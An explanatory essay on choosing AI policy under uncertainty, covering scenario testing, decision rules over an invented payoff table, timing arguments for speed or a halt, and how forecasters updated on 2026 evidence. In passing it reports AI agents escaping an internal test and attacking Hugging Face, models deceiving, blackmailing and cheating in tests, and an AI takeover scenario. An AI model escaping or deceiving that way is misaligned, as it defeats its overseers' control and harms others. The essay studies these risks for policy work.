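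The group also considers laws that would make AI companies pay for the damage they cause. In *AI 2027*, such a law might prevent some careless product releases, but it would do little when OpenBrain has to choose between trusting Agent-4 and losing its lead to a Chinese rival, because no court could collect damages after an AI takeover. The group accepts that liability could still work against ordinary misuse, where the courts survive and companies expect to pay. So when a policy fails in one story, the next question is whether it was meant for that kind of danger.

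Hinton's proposal for an authority like the American FDA is a good one to test with a scenario. Suppose that in July 2026 companies had needed its approval before releasing a new model. OpenAI's agents would still have attacked Hugging Face, because they escaped during a test inside the company, before any decision about release. Hinton could repair the plan by giving the authority power over dangerous tests as well, much as the FDA supervises trials of new drugs before it approves them. The scenario shows that approval at the point of release would come too late for at least one kind of accident, though it doesn't show that his proposal is bad.

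A writer can easily cheat at scenario scrutiny by assuming whatever the story needs, such as that China signs a treaty or that a chief executive is honest. The AI Futures Project therefore recommends asking "what if" questions, such as what happens if alignment is much harder than expected or if the chief executive secretly wants to be a dictator. An opponent of the policy will usually ask better questions than its author. A useful variation is to let the opponent write every other event in the scenario, provided each is plausible.

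The method can also mislead people who use it honestly. Leaders don't always follow their interests, so a story in which everybody acts sensibly may leave out pride, anger and simple mistakes. Writers may also grow more confident as they add detail, even about parts of the story they still don't understand. Kokotajlo's group warns about this, and about becoming too attached to one scenario, which is partly why it writes several. It compares a scenario to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid, which is necessary but not sufficient to win the contract.

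In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published its long scenario, *AI 2040*, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers believe that people can slow superintelligence down but can't prevent it. The 2040 date depends on governments doing what the group wants, so citing the title as a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive misreads it.

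The same arithmetic applies to this plan as to any other scenario. If a US–China agreement had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 60% chance of lasting ten years. That isn't a reason to reject the plan, since even an agreement that failed after six years would have given people six years to prepare. But anyone who supports the plan should also write a scenario in which the agreement collapses in 2036, and describe what both governments would do immediately afterward.

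## Choosing policies that do not depend on one scenario

A government that has written five scenarios must still choose one budget and one set of laws. It could choose the policies that best suit the scenario it finds most likely, which is risky when nobody can justify the probabilities. It could instead look for a robust policy, one that does acceptably well in most of the scenarios even if it is not the best in any of them.

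### Starting from the plan instead of the prediction

Most planners predict the future first and then choose a policy to suit the prediction. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) describe two problems with this approach in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*. People who disagree about the prediction argue about it and never reach the decision, while those who agree become overconfident and choose a plan that fails when the future turns out differently.

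Their alternative, robust decision making, starts with a plan and tries to break it.

1. The people involved agree on their goals, their options and what they are unsure about.
2. Analysts run each plan through a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, changing the assumptions each time.
3. They look for what the failures have in common.
4. They amend the plan, compare the cost of the change with the failures it prevents, and start again.

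In 2007 researchers from RAND tested a Southern California water agency's 25-year plan, which had ignored climate change, in 200 possible futures. In about 120 of them, the plan's total cost was at least 20% above the best estimate, a result the agency counted as failure. The plan failed only when three things happened together: rainfall dropped by at least 10%, less of it soaked into the ground, and climate change reduced imported water more than expected.

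The agency could use this result without predicting rainfall. It could keep its near-term projects, check every five years whether demand was outgrowing supply, and act if the gap passed a set size. That change alone reduced the failures from about 120 to about 30. With some extra recycling and storage, they fell to 25.

As with any set of scenarios, these counts depend on which futures were chosen, so they aren't probabilities. Including more dry futures among the 200 would have made every plan look worse, so the final plan's one-in-eight failure count is not its chance of failing.

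The same approach can show when a conclusion depends on a single assumption. In 2007 Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. Two government bodies had estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but they assumed that a future Congress would pay nothing to uninsured victims of a large attack. RAND varied 17 uncertain factors and found that the guarantee would save taxpayers money under almost any other assumption about Congress. Arguments about AI often depend on similar guesses, such as whether governments would lift a halt to AI development once it was safe.

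No model of AI development deserves as much trust as a model of rainfall and reservoirs. People can still use the method by working through a few scenarios on paper, but the results can't be more reliable than their guesses.

### Three decision rules and an invented table

Suppose a group of governments is choosing among three policies. Under full speed, nobody deliberately delays development. Under paced development, companies keep developing AI but slow down at agreed points to work on safety, roughly as Amodei proposed in September 2026. Under a long halt, nobody trains more capable systems for many years. The payoffs below are invented and run from 0 (catastrophe) to 100 (the best outcome).

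| | A: alignment is easy | B: it is solvable with time | C: it is not solvable soon | D: AI advances slowly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 100 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Paced development | 85 | 75 | 20 | 75 |
| Long halt | 40 | 60 | 60 | 40 |

The standard rule in economics is to maximise expected value. If p(s) is the probability of scenario s, and u(a, s) is the payoff of policy a in that scenario, the rule is to choose the policy with the highest

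Σ p(s) × u(a, s).

If all four scenarios are equally likely, pacing scores 63.75 and the other two score 50. This rule's known fault is that it needs probabilities, which people can't agree on here.

The calculation is still useful in reverse. Lempert and colleagues recommend asking what people would have to believe to choose one option over another. Suppose someone picks a probability for one scenario and divides the rest equally among the other three. The halt then has the highest expected value if the probability of C is above about 44%, and full speed does if the probability of A is above about 61%. Two people on opposite sides of one of these thresholds can see that they disagree about how likely that scenario is.

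A strict precautionary rule, known as maximin, is to make the worst case as good as possible:

choose the policy with the highest minₛ u(a, s).

The worst payoffs are 0 for full speed, 20 for pacing and 40 for the halt, so the halt ranks first. This comparison is flawed because it uses only each policy's worst payoff. The halt would still rank first if scenario C had a one-in-a-million chance of happening, or if full speed had a payoff of a billion in scenario A.

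Minimax regret is a compromise. Regret is how much worse a policy does in a scenario than the best available policy for that scenario, and the rule is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

minₐ maxₛ [best payoff in s − u(a, s)].

| | A | B | C | D | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 0 | 55 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Paced development | 15 | 0 | 40 | 5 | 40 |
| Long halt | 60 | 15 | 0 | 40 | 60 |

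Pacing wins, since it is never more than 40 points worse than the best choice. But this rule has an odd fault: adding a losing option can change the winner. Suppose we add the option of dismantling the world's largest data centres, with payoffs of 10, 30, 85 and 10. Its largest regret is 90, so it comes last. But it raises the best payoff in C from 60 to 85, which raises pacing's largest regret from 40 to 65, while the halt's stays at 60. The halt now wins, although the payoffs of pacing and the halt have not changed.

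Robust decision making has no single formula like this. The governments might decide that any payoff of 50 or more is acceptable. Pacing would then be acceptable in A, B and D but not in C, so they would try to improve it there. They could agree in advance to switch from pacing to a halt if researchers find clear evidence that alignment isn't working. Suppose preparing for this switch lowers the payoffs slightly in A and D, and the amended policy's payoffs in A to D are 80, 75, 50 and 70. The policy is now acceptable in all four scenarios, and its largest regret is 20.

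That fix works only if the evidence arrives in time. Otherwise, the payoff in C falls back to 20. A false alarm in A could also lower the payoff substantially, because the world would stop unnecessarily.

### How the payoffs decide the result

Pacing wins partly because of the payoffs in this table. If the halt's payoff in A rises from 40 to 60, perhaps because most of the benefits would still arrive later, its largest regret falls to 40 and it ties with pacing.

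People who want a halt could raise a stronger objection by asking why pacing gets 20 points in C, a scenario in which nobody can solve the problem soon. The best answer is that slower development gives people more chances to notice the problem and stop, but Yudkowsky would probably reject that answer. If pacing and full speed both end in extinction in C, and extinction counts as −100, each has a regret of 160 there, and the halt wins easily.

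Advocates of speed would change other numbers. They might give the halt only 10 in C, because a rival would build the system anyway. They might also raise full speed to 60 in B, because developers would fix problems as they appeared, and lower pacing to 70 in A, because people would die while waiting for cures. Full speed would then have the smallest maximum regret, at 20, compared with 30 for pacing and 60 for the halt.

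None of these people has made an arithmetic error. Filling in such a table is useful mainly because they can then argue about two or three numbers instead of about who is reckless or hysterical.

### Preparing without a date

Sarma and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the arrival of AGI. They want governments to use forecasts to structure scenarios, not as dates to plan around. They think governments should prepare for AGI the way defence officials prepare for a crisis over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely it is.

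A common argument for preparing early is that preparing too late would do more harm than preparing too soon. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, dangerous systems may be in use without safeguards. A government that prepared in the 2020s would have spent money on testing and expertise that it could use even if AGI didn't arrive until 2050.

Sarma and colleagues accept this for testing and security but warn against extending it too far. Badly designed rules can favour large companies that can afford lawyers, hold back defensive uses of AI, and discourage research whose absence nobody will notice. These harms are easy to overlook because they are spread out and have no obvious victims.

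They therefore sort policies by how much each one depends on when AGI arrives. Strict safety requirements in the next year or two make sense mainly if AGI is near, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs makes sense mainly if it is far off. Other policies are worth having in either case.

| Policy | When to act |
|---|---|
| Government expertise, model testing and forums for international coordination | Now, whatever the date |
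| Security against dangerous capabilities | When a model demonstrates the capability, even before its release |
| Support for AI research and talent | Continuously |
| Help for displaced workers | When jobs or wages change, with the necessary systems built beforehand |

Whether continuous support for AI research is a good policy depends on how hard alignment is, not on when AGI arrives. In scenario C, money that speeds up the most capable systems makes things worse whether they arrive in 2030 or 2050. Sarma and colleagues wrote mainly for American officials and treat American leadership in AI as a goal, so someone who wants a halt would reject that row of the table.

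They also recommend that officials name triggers in advance, which are observable events that would give them reason to reconsider their plans. If AI systems substantially automate more than 50% of AI research, or can complete several-week software projects on their own, plans that assume AGI is distant need revision.

The 50% trigger is hard to apply. AI might write 90% of a laboratory's code while people still choose every experiment, and officials could disagree about whether that laboratory had passed the threshold or was far below it. The companies also hold most of the data. Sarma and colleagues expect them to hesitate to share it, since reporting a high figure may invite regulation that competitors escape. They suggest common standards of measurement, either voluntary or arranged by governments.

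They also don't want officials to commit in advance to a fixed response when AI crosses some threshold. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and other milestones that would once have seemed remarkable, and policy barely changed. They conclude that officials can't specify the right threshold or response far ahead, and should use such indicators to update their assessment.

That is reasonable, but a trigger that doesn't commit anyone to anything is easy to ignore. The water agency's plan worked better in the tests because a growing gap led to action. One compromise would be to require a decision without specifying its outcome in advance. For example, once independent examiners confirmed the 50% figure, a government would have sixty days to change its policy or publish its reasons for keeping it.

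Even good triggers may come too late for governments to prepare. Some heads of leading laboratories expect AGI within one to four years, and Sarma and colleagues admit that many of their proposed preparations would not be ready in that time. They advise starting with whatever governments can do quickly.

### The case for speed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make the dangers of AI a serious subject, has recently argued for moving fairly fast. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and reversing ageing.

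His simplest calculation compares launching now with never launching. He gives the average living person another 40 years without superintelligence. With it, he assumes that everyone would have roughly the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people more years on average when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

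which holds for any risk below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised the remaining 40 years only to 60, the limit would be 33%.

Waiting is a third option, since alignment research may reduce the risk. Bostrom assumes that the risk starts at p₀ and shrinks at a steady rate r. If m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch and m₁ the rate after a successful one, the best time to wait is

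t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or no time at all if this is negative. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about nine years, and the risk at launch is still about 19%. If research reduced the risk by only 1% a year, waiting would achieve too little and he would launch at once. If it cut the risk by 90% a year, he would need to wait less than two years.

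The formula overstates how many people would die during a short delay, because Bostrom uses a constant death rate to keep the mathematics simple. The 170,000 daily deaths come to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the people alive. Under his rate, 2.5% would die each year, about three times as many. Real people are less likely than this to die soon and more likely to die when they are old. The difference matters at moderate levels of risk. If the risk is 10% and a year of research would lower it to 9%, launching immediately is still better under his formula. But a one-point reduction saves 80 million lives on average, more than the 62 million people who would die during the year of waiting.

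Bostrom tries several refinements. If people value their thousandth year less than their fiftieth, longer waits become somewhat more attractive. The old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain and less to lose from an early launch, so giving extra weight to the worst off favors a shorter wait.

His advice is to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means building the system quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full use. He expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers have the actual system to study. He would base the length of the pause on test results, much as the water agency used its five-yearly checks to decide what to build. Yudkowsky and Soares would repeat their objection that a system strong enough to take over is too dangerous to test.

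The other main argument for speed is that rivals may not stop. Anthropic made this argument when it dropped its promise to pause, and Bostrom adds that the work could move to less cooperative countries or secret military programmes. Computer chips would keep improving during a pause, so progress afterwards could be sudden and harder to manage. Pausing too early might also discredit a later pause that was needed more.

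He is more favourable to a leading company using up its lead to take extra precautions, because that pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that current leads are only a few months. If two countries are equally advanced, he suggests that both suspend their largest training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors confirming that the main computing centres are idle.

### The case for a halt

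The best argument for a halt is that governments can lift it if it proves unnecessary, while nobody can undo extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty with no end date that covers advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Bostrom notes that even they seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay, so the halt they want may not be permanent.

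A halt is not perfectly reversible, though, because the deaths that occur during it cannot be undone. Officials might also renew it at every review, since there would always be a reason to wait one more year, and a government strong enough to enforce it worldwide might be hard to remove. The argument from irreversibility therefore depends on the further claim that the end of humanity is much worse than the deaths of the people alive at the time.

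Bostrom deliberately leaves that claim out. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only the interests of existing people, but he said in the LessWrong discussion of the paper that he would not endorse this view all things considered. Jan Kulveit objected that existing people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that counting years of life misses this. Other commenters asked why Bostrom ignored outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude, and why he gave so little attention to medical research that might extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer.

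In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Häggström calls arguing for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58, but his age hasn't made him want to hurry, because he fears that AI could kill him before he is 65.

If the goal is humanity's survival, the relevant harm from delaying advanced AI is the risk that something else destroys humanity first, rather than the ordinary deaths that occur in the meantime. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) argues that delay tends to reduce the total risk when the danger from AI is high compared with all the others, and to increase it when that danger is comparatively low. The other dangers include engineered pathogens, which a safe superintelligence might help to prevent.

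Suppose those other dangers add 0.1 percentage points of risk a year, and research reduces the risk from AI by a tenth each year. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it removes more risk than it adds, which is true until the risk from AI falls to about 1%. From a starting point of 50%, that takes about 38 years. Bostrom's formula gave nine years for the same starting risk and the same research, and the difference is entirely due to whose future each calculation counts.

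Even on this view, the acceptable risk isn't zero. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily taking a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity. Binder also found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept larger risks, so spreading safety techniques might not always make the world safer.

Whether a treaty would hold can matter as much as whose future counts. Someone who cares about all future generations and puts the risk from AI at 10% would, with the same assumptions about research and other dangers, want to wait about 22 years. Now suppose she expects a 5% chance each year that someone breaks the treaty and builds superintelligence in secret, with a 50% chance of killing everyone. Each year of waiting then adds about 2.5 percentage points of risk, while research removes only one. She should want the careful developers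 to go ahead at once, even though her values and her estimate of their risk have not changed.

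## Changing one's mind when evidence arrives

Triggers are useful only if people revise their beliefs by a sensible amount when one occurs. An event supports a view to the extent that it was more likely under that view than under its rival, and how shocking it was doesn't matter by itself.

Bayes' rule, in its odds form, gives the size of the change:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | catastrophe is coming) / P(evidence | it is not).

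The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if catastrophe is coming, divided by the probability of seeing it if catastrophe is not coming. Someone who puts catastrophe at 10% has odds of 1 to 9. If she sees evidence that is three times as likely if catastrophe is coming, she multiplies her odds by 3 to get 3 to 9, or a probability of 25%. If the evidence is equally likely either way, the ratio is 1 and she should stay at 10%.

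Nobody can measure how likely an event would be if AI were heading for catastrophe, or if it weren't, but guessing these likelihoods helps to show where people disagree. Suppose a researcher put the chance of catastrophe at 10%. She thought AI agents had an 80% chance of breaking into another company's systems by the end of 2026 if catastrophe was coming, and a 40% chance if it wasn't. The attack on Hugging Face should then raise her estimate to about 18%. A colleague who also started at 10%, but expected careless testing to cause such an accident in either case, with chances of 95% and 90%, should move only to 10.5%.

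She should also have been ready to lower her estimate. On her figures, the chance of an attack was 44%, and a year without one would have lowered her estimate to about 3.6%. The average of 18% after an attack and 3.6% after none, weighted by how likely each was, is the 10% she started with. If she would have stayed at 10% after a year without an attack, her estimate could only have risen.

### What Amodei changed between 2024 and 2026

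Dario Amodei has explained his hopes and fears at length several times, so readers can compare what he wrote before and after the events of 2026.

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei asked how much faster biology would advance with far more intelligence. He expected some obstacles to remain, because cells take time to grow and clinical trials need patients and regulators. But he thought that a fairly small number of discoveries, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drive most of the progress, and that more capable researchers could make them much more often. He estimated a speed-up of about ten times, so five to ten years with powerful AI would bring the medical progress that people would otherwise make in fifty to a hundred.

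He used "powerful AI" to mean a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, which could work alone for days or weeks and run as millions of copies. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026. That essay was mainly about benefits, and he argued for them by reasoning about bottlenecks, since nobody had such a system to test.

In January 2026, Amodei turned to the dangers of AI in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He asked readers to imagine a country of 50 million geniuses appearing in about 2027. Its inhabitants might have hostile goals, or they might help a terrorist or a dictator. Even a peaceful country could put huge numbers of people out of work, or change the world too quickly for it to stay stable. He still believed that people could overcome the risks if they acted decisively and carefully, and wrote that "our odds are good".

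He now had more evidence to cite. AI models had begun to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems, and some of the best engineers he knew were handing over almost all their coding. But models had also deceived, blackmailed and cheated in tests. He concluded that misalignment was a real risk, but he rejected the argument from first principles that it was inevitable, or even probable.

The main change from 2024 was in emphasis, as he said himself. He gave no overall probability of catastrophe in January 2026, so there is no number to compare. Restating the earlier essay, he wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, which would mean 2027 or 2028. In 2024 he had named 2026 as the earliest date, so the earliest date had slipped by about a year while staying the same distance away. That date was only a lower limit. He also gave "a very strong chance" of powerful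 AI within the next few years, which is a firmer claim but still hard to test.

Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* makes a similar complaint about a prediction from Amodei's company. It gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but asks for a more precise one, with intermediate predictions that people could check before the deadline. It also says the prediction is unlikely to come true.

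In a January essay, Amodei said what might change his mind about policy. He wanted limited rules for the time being, and thought much more significant action would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi found the essay consistent with Amodei's earlier statements, but accused him of caricaturing people who were more worried and of asking for too little. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who takes a whole day to say hello.

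Then, in September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Amodei's hopes were as high as ever. He thought AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and he mentioned his father, who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He feared loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption, all of which he had discussed in January.

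Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* reports that Amodei proposed three steps and gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI was becoming able to develop better AI, and this could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine models during training.
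2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where necessary.
3. Democratic governments seek similar agreements with authoritarian ones, although it would be hard to verify that they kept them.

Anthropic promised to take the first step alone. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little to address Amodei's first reason for slowing down, because companies use unreleased models to build the next ones.

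Amodei's first reason should have changed his mind less than his second. In January he had already written that AI was speeding up Anthropic's work and that this would "accelerate rapidly in the coming months and years". Someone who confidently predicts an event should hardly change his mind when it happens. Progress that was faster than he expected could still justify a change, and he did write that AI had advanced "drastically fast" since about the summer. The attack on Hugging Face is a better reason because it happened outside a laboratory experiment and was more likely if training easily produces dangerous behaviour than if such behaviour is rare. It also roughly met the condition he had set in January, though that condition was loose enough for many other events to meet it too.

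So his policy changed a great deal, but his hopes hardly changed. He presumably thinks the risk is higher if companies continue at full speed, but he didn't give a new figure to compare with his earlier 10 to 25%.

Amodei (2026) explained part of the reason in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. That is reasonable, and it means someone can call for a slowdown without becoming more pessimistic overall. But it also makes his view harder to check. He could solve this by giving separate probabilities of disaster with and without a slowdown.

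### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project makes its own forecasts easier to check. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the first part of their scenario with events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They judged that progress on what they could measure was about 65% as fast as predicted, and that most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, a development that the scenario expected to take twelve months would take about eighteen and a half. By July, they had more data and had raised the figure to about 75%, at which the same development would take sixteen months.

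The grade depends on how one averages the predictions. Grouping them by category gave between 58% and 66%. The individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but Lifland and Kokotajlo considered these figures a worse indicator. Scores also varied a lot between predictions. In the first grading, the speed-up that AI gave to AI research was only about 17% of what the scenario had predicted by then, and this quantity mattered most for the rest of the story.

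The 65% result is strong evidence for *AI 2027* over a forecaster who expected almost none of the events it predicted, but evidence against it if the alternative is a forecaster who predicted the same events at two-thirds of the speed.

The group has also moved its dates in both directions. During 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for AGI from about 2028 to about 2030. In 2026, he and his colleagues moved their dates earlier, though they didn't always forecast the same milestone. One milestone is an Automated Coder, AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A harder one is a Superhuman AI Researcher, AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

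| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Around the end of 2025 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo's median: late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Kokotajlo: 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | All the forecasters: probably in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change partly to newly tested models and to an improved version of METR's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model can complete with a given reliability. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of its doubling time from five and a half months to four.

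In the August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates only slightly but admitted that their time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knew how long a time horizon AI would need to replace programmers, or whether any length would be enough. They added a second method, which extrapolates how much AI speeds up engineers at leading companies. It is usually a good sign when forecasters change a method for stated reasons before it has produced an embarrassing result.

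### The METR report and the revisions of November 2026

The next surprise came less than three months later, on 5 November, when METR published the review that Paul Christiano cited in his lectures, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's staff had spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave METR free use of its models.

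METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. From October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models grew 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident the cause was not faster growth in the computing power used for training. In informal polls and interviews, employees with access to the strongest internal model said it made them about twelve times as productive, but people are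 poor judges of how long their work would have taken without help.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling of overall progress would require a much larger effect on the researchers. Better models come from better methods and from more computing power. If computing power grows at its usual rate, the methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods also takes both labour and experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally,

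rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments).

With the same computing power, discovering methods twice as fast requires four times the labour, and three times as fast requires nine. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when people look for them faster, so Cotra guesses that the present effect on labour is about tenfold. This is close to the employees' figure of twelve, though her answer depends heavily on the simple model. She works at METR but wasn't involved in the report, which she considers the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years, well ahead of the Hugging Face attack.

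Five days after the report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. They calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive.

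Lifland and colleagues were right to change their forecast after such a miss. If another model had given the same result a 20% chance, the evidence would favour that model over theirs by at least five to one. They said that their model had been wrong, looked for reasons and admitted that they had reached no strong conclusions.

They also reused the old model, keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, and got a median of February 2027. This is the least convincing of their calculations, because it relies on the most extreme few per cent of futures in a model that had just failed. Their simpler extrapolations ranged from July 2027 to mid-2028, and these support the general conclusion better than the February date.

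All of this depends on how fast Anthropic was really progressing. Bot Mutiny reports that different analyses of the data gave rates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, and that the figure was 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier progress was better than its scores showed. Another is that its models are less specialised for benchmarks than its competitors'.

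Whether the acceleration is 1.4-fold or 1.9-fold matters a great deal for the forecast. If AI caused 80% of a 1.4-fold acceleration, AI alone would be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.3. This would not be very surprising, because Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

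Outsiders can't settle the question from the report. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of it had more than one plausible interpretation. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. This is a serious reason for secrecy, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement, so they should change their minds less than they would if they could see the data.

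The same evidence bears on Anthropic's own safety policy. Since July, its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" has required that models improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to progress, and that AI plausibly be the cause. Anthropic told investors it might meet this threshold imminently, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had crossed an early-warning threshold. These reports could therefore lead someone to revise their timeline sharply but hardly change their view of the danger from existing models.

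In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam draws the opposite conclusion from data on how people use AI inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that the tasks AI can complete in real research are much shorter than METR's benchmarks or *AI 2027* suggest. At OpenAI, the length of tasks AI could complete with 80% reliability also grew far more slowly between June and October than either implied. Benchmarks favour tasks with clear right answers because a computer can mark them, but ordinary work is messier.

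This is good evidence against treating a benchmark trend as a measure of everything a researcher does. It is weaker evidence against METR's finding, because Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which he says has published less data. AI could also speed up research a lot while people still direct it, and METR found that human researchers remained in control.

Better measurements would help decide between Naam and the AI Futures Project, but they are becoming scarcer. On 20 November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the capabilities of public models were also getting harder to measure. When two very different models can both pass nearly every task in a test, a near-perfect score is almost as likely from one as from the other, so it should hardly change anyone's view.

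Zvi thinks people who changed their views a lot after METR's report must have made a mistake before it. Someone who confidently expects a report to be alarming should be alarmed before it appears. AI companies had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their work, and six weeks before the report Anthropic had estimated its own speedup at 1.5 times or more.

Under Bayes' rule, a forecaster's current probability should equal the average of the probabilities she would hold after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. Large changes can still be justified. Suppose she gives a 40% chance to a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and a 40% chance to METR finding that progress has doubled. If that finding would raise her forecast for the Researcher to 60%, any other result should lower it to about 27%. Raising it to 60% is justified as long as she would have lowered it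 had METR found anything else.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi also warns that some people are now going too far. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and points out that small changes in an accelerating trend can move the predicted date a long way. He wants plans that would work if superintelligence came in 2027 and plans that would work if it didn't.

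### Why a good record settles so little

Specialists have often underestimated the pace of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute has found that the median expert did so for AI benchmarks. In its 2022 study, superforecasters and AI specialists both put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at less than 10%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025.

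The superforecasters' mistake about mathematics is a reason to raise their 0.38% estimate of the risk of extinction, but perhaps not by much. Suppose one of them had reached about 0.4% by giving advanced AI a 20% chance of arriving this century and a 2% chance of killing everyone if it did. If she later raises the chance of arrival to 95% because of new evidence, her estimate of the risk becomes 1.9%, which is nearly five times her earlier estimate but still lower than the AI specialists' median in the same study.

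A record on benchmarks tests only the first of her two numbers. Someone else with the same excellent record could share her 95% but put the second number at 60%, which gives a risk of 57%. A reader could not tell from their records which of them to believe, since both were right about everything that has happened so far.

Forecasts about AI capabilities are resolved within months, so forecasters can find and correct their errors. But no forecast about the long-run outcome of advanced AI has ever been resolved, and we learn very little by waiting. Suppose we think the annual risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be 1% or 0.1%. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is 90.4% if the annual risk is 1% and 99% if it is 0.1%. After ten such years, we should lower the chance that the risk is 1% from 50% to only about 48%, even though the two estimates differ by a factor of ten.

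Someone who often correctly predicts what AI will be able to do next year probably knows the subject, so her estimate of when alignment must be solved still deserves attention. But she may not be as good at predicting how governments will behave in a crisis or what a superintelligence would want. Short-term questions more directly about the danger would be more useful, such as how many agents will escape from tests in 2027, or whether a method that stops one model from cheating will also work on its successor.

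### Revising badly

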